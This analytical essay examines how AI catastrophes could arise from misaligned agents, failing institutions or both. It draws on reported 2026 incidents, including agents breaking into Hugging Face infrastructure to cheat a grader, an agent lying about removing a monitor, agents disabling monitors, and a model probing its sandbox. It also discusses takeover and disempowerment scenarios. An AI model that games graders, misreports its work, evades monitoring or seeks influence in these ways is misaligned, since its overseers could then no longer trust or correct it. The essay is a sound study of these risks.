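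Two and a half hours is long enough to matter. OpenAI calculates that its agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of them. An agent working at that pace could get about a fifth of the way there in two and a half hours.

In the Hugging Face case, 23 days passed between the alarm on 27 June and the first containment measures on 20 July. The responders had traced the alarm to the right test but chose not to stop it, so most of the delay had no technical cause. OpenAI's new system for halting a model within 35 seconds would not have helped, because the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop the model.

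OpenAI's new rule is more relevant. It gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if the company had ranked it as one of the most serious. The rule therefore depends on how well staff, or the AI models that filter their alerts, judge the severity of something they have not seen before. They could easily have underrated a message board that agents had improvised in a software store.

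OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI designed the monitoring after the attack, and detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one. The earlier alarm also shows that paging people does not guarantee they will pause the agents.

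### A disaster without a misaligned agent

In the deadliest AI-related case of 2026, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. US forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help identify and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. No one has shown that an AI agent with unintended goals was involved.

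None of this is settled, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and stressed that a human makes the final decision.

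Palantir's denial and the press reports could both be right. Software can work as its makers intended and still contribute to a disaster if its data are out of date and its users no longer check them. At 1,000 targets a day, a single team working in sequence would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many teams were presumably working at once, so this figure does not establish how long anyone spent on the school, but an AI-assisted campaign at this pace can still make human approval a formality. If the inquiry confirms the press reports, Minab will be an example of automation bias and poorly maintained information, which the sociotechnical account explains without the agent account.

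The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did many things nobody intended, but there is no report that anyone died. The harm at Minab was greater, even though the technology there may have done nothing unintended. Knowing how misaligned a system is therefore helps little in predicting how much damage it will do, unless we also know what people have connected it to and how carefully they check it.

### Misaligned, over-persistent or badly configured?

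Under the broad definition of misalignment, the agents in every case except Minab were misaligned. OpenAI itself uses the word for what happened at Hugging Face. The dispute is over what kind of failure it was, which affects what would prevent another.

Bad configuration explains much of the incident, which might not have happened if the agents had been given solvable tasks and ordinary instructions. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

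But if a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would still remain, and it took only one agent to start the main message board. The configuration also does not explain why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of scope. Their instructions had told them to use only the specified flaw. An impossible task gave them a reason to cheat, but they could have reported that it was impossible instead.

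Part of the evidence for over-persistence comes from an incident that OpenAI described in July. A model designed to work for long periods spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. More time gives an agent more chances to find something it shouldn't use, and the Hugging Face agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

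In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model in the GitHub case misaligned and finds nothing very unexpected in its behaviour. He has a point, because misalignment concerns what an agent is prepared to do, while persistence is how long it keeps trying. An equally persistent agent with better aims would have spent the hour on permitted routes and then told somebody it was stuck. Describing the problem as too much persistence makes it sound like an excess of a good quality, and could lead a company to shorten its agents' working time without changing what they do in it.

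Some of the evidence does not fit over-persistence. The agent that denied removing a monitor had already finished removing it, so the lie did not help complete the migration, though it may have helped the work pass as complete. At Hugging Face, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which is odd for an agent fixated on its assigned task. Wijk and colleagues suggest caution here, because many of these agents thought the grader would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose, and because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. The sacrifices still count somewhat against the view that separate copies of a reward-seeking model will not work towards a common goal.

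The most alarming interpretation, that the agents had hidden long-term aims, has the least support. The agents almost always aimed their deception at the automated grader, and they discussed it openly in their reasoning. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, although they could not rule out that their search had missed stronger examples. The agents did gather power in a limited sense. An AI analysis classified 66 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials beyond their immediate needs. The agent account predicts this, since access is useful for almost any goal. But the agents wanted the access to cheat on a test, and there is no evidence that they would have wanted it for anything else.

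The evidence best fits the explanation that the models had learned in training to get past graders by whatever means worked. Impossible tasks led them to do this, and persistence gave them the time. OpenAI plans to train models not to exploit graders and to tighten security, monitoring and incident response, but its plan lists no measures to limit persistence or remove impossible tasks. It will be hard to verify whether the training works, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may also learn to pass the tests for that tendency.

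### What the public record leaves out

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary disclosure system on 16 September, with six reports. By 16 October the company had published 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), and most of the incidents dated from May or June. The number of known cases tripled in a month because OpenAI disclosed more of them, so the increase doesn't show whether its agents were behaving better or worse.

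Collections of incidents have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 taken from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also chose the cheating attempts that seemed most interesting from its own tests, so the list is not a measure of how common any behaviour is. Pistillo and colleagues cite news reports of similar break-ins by agents from Google and Meta, which suggests that such break-ins are not confined to the two companies that have published most about them.

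The reported incidents could understate or overstate the problem. They could understate it because companies may keep quiet about embarrassing cases, and nobody can report an incident that an agent successfully concealed. They could overstate it because the Hugging Face attack came from a test with unusually weak safeguards, and the public hears about the few runs that go wrong but not the millions that go well. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent investigators study the most serious ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. The proposal focuses on the agents' motives, but an investigator who also had access to the staff involved could find out why the advice on 27 June was to carry on.

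The agent cases caused little harm compared with a catastrophe, and it is difficult to judge how much more they could have caused. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack shows that agents can carry out a complex operation over several days without human direction, but it cannot show whether the next serious incident will be worse, or whether people will get another warning first.

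No incident shows the full loop, in which an institution's failures make agents worse and the agents then weaken the institution further. The Hugging Face incident shows the first half. Staff missed the message board, training probably reinforced the habit of using it, and later agents exploited the remaining gaps. The October incidents show a small part of the second half, but OpenAI noticed, and the weakened monitoring caused no known harm.

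In July the agents' misbehaviour led to better oversight. Their traffic overwhelmed the software store, which prompted the first serious investigation, and their later activity set off the alarm that ended the tests. OpenAI then extended its monitoring and tightened its rules. This depended on the agents being easy to notice, and agents that sent fewer messages might have kept using the store for much longer.

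## From contained incidents to irreversible catastrophe

Hugging Face ended the July attack by shutting the agents out. Its engineers still controlled their own systems, and the services they relied on were working normally. A local failure becomes catastrophic when people can no longer respond in this way and many lives depend on whatever has failed.

Suppose AI agents order the medicines for every hospital in a country. If the agents fail at one hospital, nearby hospitals can lend it stock. But if every hospital uses the same model, the agents could fail everywhere in the same week, leaving no hospital with stock to spare. Staff could go back to ordering by telephone only if some of them still know how and the suppliers still employ people to answer. If hospitals hold ten days of stock, a two-day failure is a nuisance but a month-long one kills patients, even though the same fault may cause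 either.

The outcome therefore depends on how many people rely on the agents, whether anyone can do the work without them, how many agents fail at once, and whether people can still repair or replace them. Drift and deskilling can worsen all these conditions even if no agent is misaligned. Misalignment matters most for repair, because a misaligned agent might work against the people trying to regain control.

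### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people cannot direct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. Official definitions differ on how lasting it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include an agent cheating on a test. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

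*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The playbook sets the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. None of the agent incidents of 2026 is known to have cost anywhere near that much, so they would all count as deviations.

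Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the others included pandemics, war and failures of critical infrastructure. The scale's maximum is $550 trillion, so bounded loss of control covers a nearly 400,000-fold range of losses, which makes the category too broad to be much help in deciding what to prepare for.

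The researchers wanted to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but used the same economic estimate for both. A sudden disaster and a slow one with equal costs therefore get the same score, although the slow one leaves more time to step in. An economic measure would also miss the harm if a society grew richer while its people lost all say in how it was run. Stix and colleagues left out this kind of disempowerment because it is so uncertain, but it is the main topic of several other accounts.

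Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful for understanding hybrid pathways. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough ability, access and permission to cause loss of control once something triggers it. Competition pushes companies and governments towards this state, because they gain by giving AI more important work and more freedom to do it. Complacent overseers can also contribute. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists about 30 general ways control can fail. In one, the overseer trusts a system because of its past performance and stops scrutinising what it produces.

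A misaligned agent or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a threat of loss of control. Stix and colleagues think society will very probably face such a threat eventually, since nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen. They do not estimate probabilities, and people may still avert a loss of control if they can switch the system off in time.

### Christiano's "What failure looks like"

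Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how society could become this vulnerable without anyone choosing it. Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, expected AI systems to spread widely through the economy before anything went badly wrong.

The first part of his scenario is about goals that are easy to measure. AI trained by trial and error gets better at whatever its trainers can measure, and a fall in reported crimes is easier to measure than a fall in actual crime. A police force that relied on such systems might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper, while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving.

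For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI for this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Public discontent leads to calls for reform, but the calls are poorly directed, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Many people really are getting richer, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everyone recognises that people have lost control.

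The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would try to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well, so its scores would look much like those of a system that simply did what people wanted. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He also saw reason for hope, because gradual training might produce roughly well-behaved systems before any were sophisticated enough to seek influence in this way.

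Overseers can remove influence-seekers only if they understand things that the influence-seekers do not. Once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems have to oversee them, and some of these overseers may seek influence too.

At first, influence-seekers gain ground by being useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) thought this point was still some way off. He said that if every system trained with deep learning had turned against humanity that year, people would probably have been all right.

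Past that point, influence-seekers have more to gain from controlling what remains after a breakdown than from continuing to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then disrupts a few automated systems. Their failures put other systems in situations unlike any they were trained on, and frightened people make mistakes. These problems grow into a correlated failure of automation, after which people cannot get rid of the influence-seekers. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

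This is an early hybrid account because each half of the scenario makes the other worse. Influence-seekers can gain ground unnoticed much more easily when people no longer understand their institutions, and can in turn compromise the systems meant to catch them. Without influence-seekers, people would still lose control gradually, but they would have a better chance of recovering from a sudden breakdown.

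The systems in the first part are agents rather than passive tools, as are those in the second, and they are not narrow. Christiano and the AI researcher Richard Ngo clarified this in a later online discussion. The systems in the first part pursue the measurable targets that people gave them, whereas those in the second seek influence. Christiano saw no sharp line between the two, because a system whose target has completely lost its connection to what people wanted may behave much like one that never had that target as a goal.

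Current evidence supports the first part better than the second. The o3 experiments showed a model pursuing its grader's approval at the expense of honesty, but nobody has shown that the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted lasting influence.

### Christiano's view in 2026

In 2019 Christiano added that if AI progressed fast enough, the same problems could arise inside a single laboratory before AI had spread through society. His recent warnings are mostly about this faster version. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues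 as fast as possible.

A few days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. This is compatible with an even chance over three years, which is about 21% a year if the risk is constant, because Christiano expects much of the risk to come later.

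These figures are one expert's judgement about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked against a track record. Christiano has followed the field closely for years and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die, warns OpenAI*).

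Far fewer institutions matter in the faster version. Christiano told Patel that companies' methods of assessing and governing risk are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He also worries that their security is too weak. If a company delayed using a very powerful model for safety reasons, somebody might steal the model or the methods behind it, which would make slowing down risky.

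Governments might also struggle to contain a misaligned AI system. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. A public that already distrusted all three would be easier to confuse.

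### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People exert some control deliberately, as voters and consumers, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

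If AI takes over the work, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-funded states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. An automated police force would also remove an old safeguard, because human officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Solving the problem in one area can move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next reform harder to pass.

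Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Gradual disempowerment is a sociotechnical account because it does not require misaligned agents. Every AI system could do what its owner asked while companies and governments, each following its own incentives, together produced a world that nobody wanted. Misaligned agents could make it a hybrid pathway, for example by lobbying against human control or concealing how little of it remained. They would also help to explain why the loss of control was permanent. Without them, the explanation has to be that anyone who tried to restore human control would fall behind competitors, and that people no longer have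 the economic or political power to force the change.

### The perfect storm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms from AI gradually make society more fragile until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices give criminals a way into important networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack that uses AI then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder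 to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario does not require a misaligned agent either, since Kasirzadeh leaves open who launches the cyberattack. If people launched it, the catastrophe would combine misuse of AI with weakened institutions. If an agent launched it while pursuing a goal nobody intended, the scenario would be a hybrid pathway. The damage could be similar in both cases, because it depends mostly on how fragile society has become.

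The claim that society could not recover is the hardest to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more closely connected. She cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. The pandemic supports her point that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. An irreversible collapse would also have to destroy the means of recovery. Her scenario includes this possibility but doesn't show how it would happen.

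### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios portray society as too passive. He argues that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their freedom may organise against the technology responsible. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stricter rules than the United States, for example, and China's government keeps tight control over how companies use AI.

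Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a political upheaval before the technology arrives, changing or stopping its development. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

His criticism makes a smooth, worldwide decline seem less likely, but it is only partly reassuring. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanization, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss resistance, and expect automated surveillance and policing to make it harder. They also point out that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least control.

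Open conflict could also make a catastrophe more likely. In Christiano's scenario, a conflict between states is one of the shocks that could set off the correlated failure, and an AI system could divide its opponents more easily if they were already fighting. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress resistance and come out stronger, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public did.

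### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against catastrophe in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will be important in the way electricity and the internet are, but will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, which usually takes decades. A hospital cannot hand its work to a new model the day it is released, because it first has to test the model, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators.

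Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. An agent may be able to write excellent software without having permission to install it. Companies can limit an agent's access, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs. A system that was dangerously literal in following instructions would probably fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

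This is a strong argument against any scenario in which every important institution soon depends on AI. It is weaker for AI companies, which have adopted AI very quickly, as Anthropic's own figures show. If the danger first arises inside an AI company, as Christiano now fears, slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent it.

Limits on access work only if companies apply them. In the October incidents at OpenAI, agents switched off their monitors. An ordinary access rule could have prevented this, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is feasible. But the incidents also show that a leading company may not take a simple precaution until something goes wrong. Early failures are also more likely to expose clumsy systems than systems that behave well whenever a failure would make people trust them less.

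### Learning from accidents

Institutions often fix their weaknesses after a visible accident, which may be the best reason to doubt that a series of incidents will end in catastrophe. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the July attack and again after the September escape. Common-cause failures at US nuclear plants became much rarer over two decades. If AI companies learned as well as the nuclear industry did, each incident would make the next one less likely.

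But fixing small problems could make a large one harder to foresee. *What failure looks like* points out that expensive precautions may not win support without a clear warning, and that a society good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized failure to serve as that warning. That society might keep relying more on AI until its first serious failure is too large to survive.

Correction can also teach an AI system to prevent further correction. In his 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a system that misbehaves, disables a server and then gets a low score from a person. Training might teach it to stop misbehaving, or to make sure that nobody ever gives it a low score. He did not know which was more likely, but he expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real. The way the Hugging Face agents behaved towards the grader they expected is some evidence of the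 second response.

Institutions may also respond too slowly. Suppose it takes a year to investigate an accident, agree on new rules and train staff to follow them, while companies release a more capable model every four months. By the time the rules take effect, the newest models are three generations ahead of the one that caused the accident. OpenAI reacted much faster than this in 2026, but a government or an international body might not.

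Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for this argument because it may involve no accident. People would have to act on a slow loss of influence while services improved and incomes rose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this loss directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output or of major corporate decisions. Jedlička notes that societies have often escaped technological traps but warns against survivorship bias. We know about those escapes because we are here to study them, and they do not guarantee that we will escape again.

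The argument that people will learn from failures is therefore strongest when those failures are visible, limited and brief, as almost all failures of AI agents have been so far. It is much weaker for failures that agents conceal, or for a first disaster that destroys the ability to respond.

### Severe harm, lasting disempowerment and extinction

Writers on AI risk often use "existential catastrophe" both for human extinction and for a permanent loss of humanity's potential. As a result, an argument that AI could cause one can look like an argument that it could cause the other.

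| Account | Severe harm | Lasting disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Follows if a trigger occurs and people cannot contain it | Outside their scope | Included as the highest degree, without an estimate of its likelihood |
| *What failure looks like* | Follows from the correlated failure | The main conclusion | Left open |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possible but not necessary | The main conclusion | A plausible further step |
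| Kasirzadeh | Well supported | Follows only if society cannot rebuild | Possible, but the scenario does not show how |

Severe harm is the easiest outcome to establish, because it requires only a powerful system, broad access and controls that fail. The CrowdStrike outage caused enormous losses with no AI agent involved. Misaligned agents would be another cause of such disasters.

Disempowerment would last only if something stopped people from taking back control. In *What failure looks like*, capable AI systems stop them by working to keep their own influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people have lost the bargaining power they would need. The first scenario depends on influence-seeking agents that nobody has yet observed. The second depends on AI replacing human labour almost everywhere, and on competition staying so strong that governments cannot agree to limit it.

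People could lose power and still survive, so extinction would take a further step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for basic resources, and that an economy run for machines might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. They also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. His estimate is also a personal judgement, and he assumes that AI-run industries could sustain themselves without people.

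Christiano is more cautious about predicting extinction than takeover, though Wells reports that in his Toronto lecture he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, if the environment became uninhabitable. He considers the end of human self-determination terrible even if everyone survives. Even the quieter versions of his scenario could turn violent. A commenter on *What failure looks like* pointed out that by then most effective armies would probably be automated, so people who tried to take back control might face military force they could not defeat.

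Misaligned agents matter more to the argument that humanity could go extinct than to the argument that it could suffer severe harm. A collapse caused by fragile institutions would probably leave survivors, who could start to rebuild. If capable AI systems also survived and competed with them for land and energy, those systems could prevent the rebuilding.

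## Do hybrid pathways dissolve the opposition between agent and system?

The opposition between agent and system raises three separate questions: whether AI catastrophes come in two kinds, whether agents and institutions are separate causes, and whether they need separate remedies. A hybrid pathway needs both a failing institution and a misaligned agent, but concluding from this that the choice between blaming the agent and blaming the system was always a false one conflates these questions.

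The answers can differ, as they do for a fire. Every fire needs both fuel and oxygen, so it makes no sense to sort fires into those caused by fuel and those caused by oxygen. But fuel and oxygen are different things, and a firefighter can often put out a fire by removing either one.

### Arguments for dissolving it

The French sociologist Bruno Latour makes the most radical argument in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999). He says that a person holding a gun is a different actor from either the person or the gun alone. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun. He therefore rejects both slogans in the American dispute over gun control, "guns kill people" and "people kill people". Latour concludes that action belongs to a whole association of people and things. For example, he attributes flying to the US Air Force rather than to the B-52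 bomber.

This description suits AI agents well. What a company calls one agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, passwords and the people who approve its requests. Latour observes that we think of an overhead projector as a single object until it breaks down and the repairers start taking out its parts. Similarly, anyone explaining the Hugging Face attack has to discuss the model, the impossible tasks, the software store and the staff on call. Objects also limit what people can do, just as no driver can order an engine to do 100 miles per gallon. This does not imply that machines think or decide as people do, as an editors' introduction to Latour's work explains.

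Andrew Critch makes a different argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them.

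Critch's main example is an economy of automated companies that keep producing more until they use up resources that people need to survive. In one version companies automate their managers first, in another they start with their engineers, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end in human extinction, because competition favours whoever automates fastest. Aligning or shutting down one AI system might not stop the process, since another could take its place.

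Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that even the agent's misbehaviour comes from society. In experiments they discuss, language models resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios that threatened their continued operation or gave them conflicting goals. Models learn from records of how people treat one another, including ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps, and Sornette and colleagues see blackmail as an extreme form of the same bargaining. Training on human feedback makes cooperation more likely but does not erase the other behaviours models have learned. The researchers conclude that the main danger is a technology that intensifies human conflicts faster than institutions can adapt, rather than a hostile machine.

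### Why they are still separate causes

These arguments show that agents and institutions shape each other, but the two could still be separate causes. One way to test this is to change one and hold the other fixed. Højmark and colleagues changed only the model. They trained an early and a late version of o3 to believe that the grader rewarded finishing a task, and the late version was more than twice as likely to break a promise in order to finish. OpenAI's agents behaved far better with the instructions and software the company uses in its products, and that difference came from what surrounded the model.

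The *Challenger* disaster also had separable causes. The O-rings stiffened in the cold regardless of what NASA's managers believed, and the managers would have been under pressure to launch even with better seals. Either better seals or a delay until warmer weather would probably have saved the crew. Latour gives a good account of who flew the shuttle, but an engineer trying to prevent the next accident needs to know which parts can be changed.

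Critch considers the agent and system views compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body. His stories are also weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that aligning individual systems would achieve little. He describes the automated companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, so the systems may have been misaligned from the start. A company whose AI served its shareholders ought to care that they were running out of drinking water. A defender of Critch could reply that the company's board may have told the AI to stop consulting the board because consultations made the company slower than its rivals. But then competition does some of its damage by making agents less aligned, so their alignment still matters.

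Sornette and colleagues explain where a tendency came from, but not where it is now. A man may have learned to bully from his father, but he is still the one doing the bullying. Some misalignment also doesn't come from human records. The boat that circled for points had learned from a score. Developers can also change inherited tendencies. Engels and Nanda found that replacing one teacher model's answers with another's could remove a tendency to blackmail, although both teachers had presumably learned from much the same human writing. Sornette and colleagues accept that a single company or state may experience AI as a shock from outside. Their claim that the danger comes from within is about humanity as a whole, so it offers little help to a manager deciding what an agent may do.

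### Do catastrophes come in two kinds?

The idea that every catastrophe can be attributed either to the agent or to the system is much harder to defend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that discussions of AI risk tended to look only at the last step before the harm, where a person misused a system or a system misbehaved. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely no matter who takes the last step. Similarly, someone studying avalanches may learn more by asking why the slope became so steep than by asking what set off the snow.

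One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash was therefore both a technical failure and a product of bad incentives.

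*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure primarily as a perspective on any risk rather than a category of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The paper lists the first half of Christiano's scenario among risks with structural causes, although the AI systems in it are also misaligned.

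The division partly reflects how researchers organise their work. Andrus and colleagues describe how AI safety developed around the danger of extinction, fair machine learning around inequality, and research on human control of autonomous machines around accidents. Each field assumes a clear boundary between social problems and its own technical ones, but its researchers drew that boundary themselves.

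### When it takes both failures

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

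We can test this definition on the fictional company whose agent narrowed a security scanner. Suppose that the agent aims either to write working software or only to get its changes approved, and that the engineers either inspect every change to the scanner or approve changes after reading a summary.

| | Engineers inspect changes | Engineers read only summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agent aims for working software | No disaster | No disaster |
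| Agent aims for approval | No disaster, because engineers reject the change | Disaster |

Only the two failures together lead to disaster. Either realigning the agent or restoring the inspections would have prevented it, so both failures were causes. But because changing one system's alignment would have been enough, DeepMind's definition excludes the disaster from structural risk. It would count as misalignment, even if commercial pressure had weakened the inspections over a year. Many hybrid pathways would be classified the same way, including those that begin with the drift Barrett and colleagues describe.

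Critch quotes a similar case from a 2020 article by AI Impacts, a research group. A man called Bob uses an AI system to get a great business, and the system gets control of the future. This happens only because Bob misuses the system and the system is also misaligned. The article describes such cases as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, rather than a rare exception.

Shah and colleagues' second description of structural risk covers harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. By this description, the same disaster does look structural, because the fictional agent intended to get its changes approved, not to harm hospitals, and the inspections declined over a year.

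Shah and colleagues could fairly reply that they never meant these categories to be exclusive. They group risks by the remedies that work against them, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures. Their defences against misalignment also include monitoring and access controls, which would help the fictional company. But they treat structural risks as beyond the scope of a technical paper. Those risks include the incentives and culture that determine whether staff keep the monitoring working, so a company could follow the paper closely, build excellent monitoring and then let it decay.

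They also argue that misalignment is a property of the AI system, and that people can assess it for specific inputs by examining the model alone. This supports treating the agent as a separate cause. But the institution provides many of those inputs, and Shah and colleagues note that a model's goals may vary with the setting in which people use it. So examining the model alone is enough only for someone who already knows what the institution will ask it to do.

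### When either failure is enough

Suppose the agent can edit the scanner without review, and overworked staff would have switched the scanner off anyway to meet a deadline. Fixing only one of these failures does not help, because the staff would still switch off the scanner if the agent were realigned, and the agent would still narrow the scanner's scope if the staff left it on.

None of the single changes DeepMind lists would have prevented this disaster, so it seems to qualify as structural, even though the misaligned agent could have caused it alone. DeepMind could answer that two separate failures are not an interaction among several parties. But it would then have to explain what counts as an interaction, and checking whether a single change would have prevented the disaster would no longer be enough to classify it.

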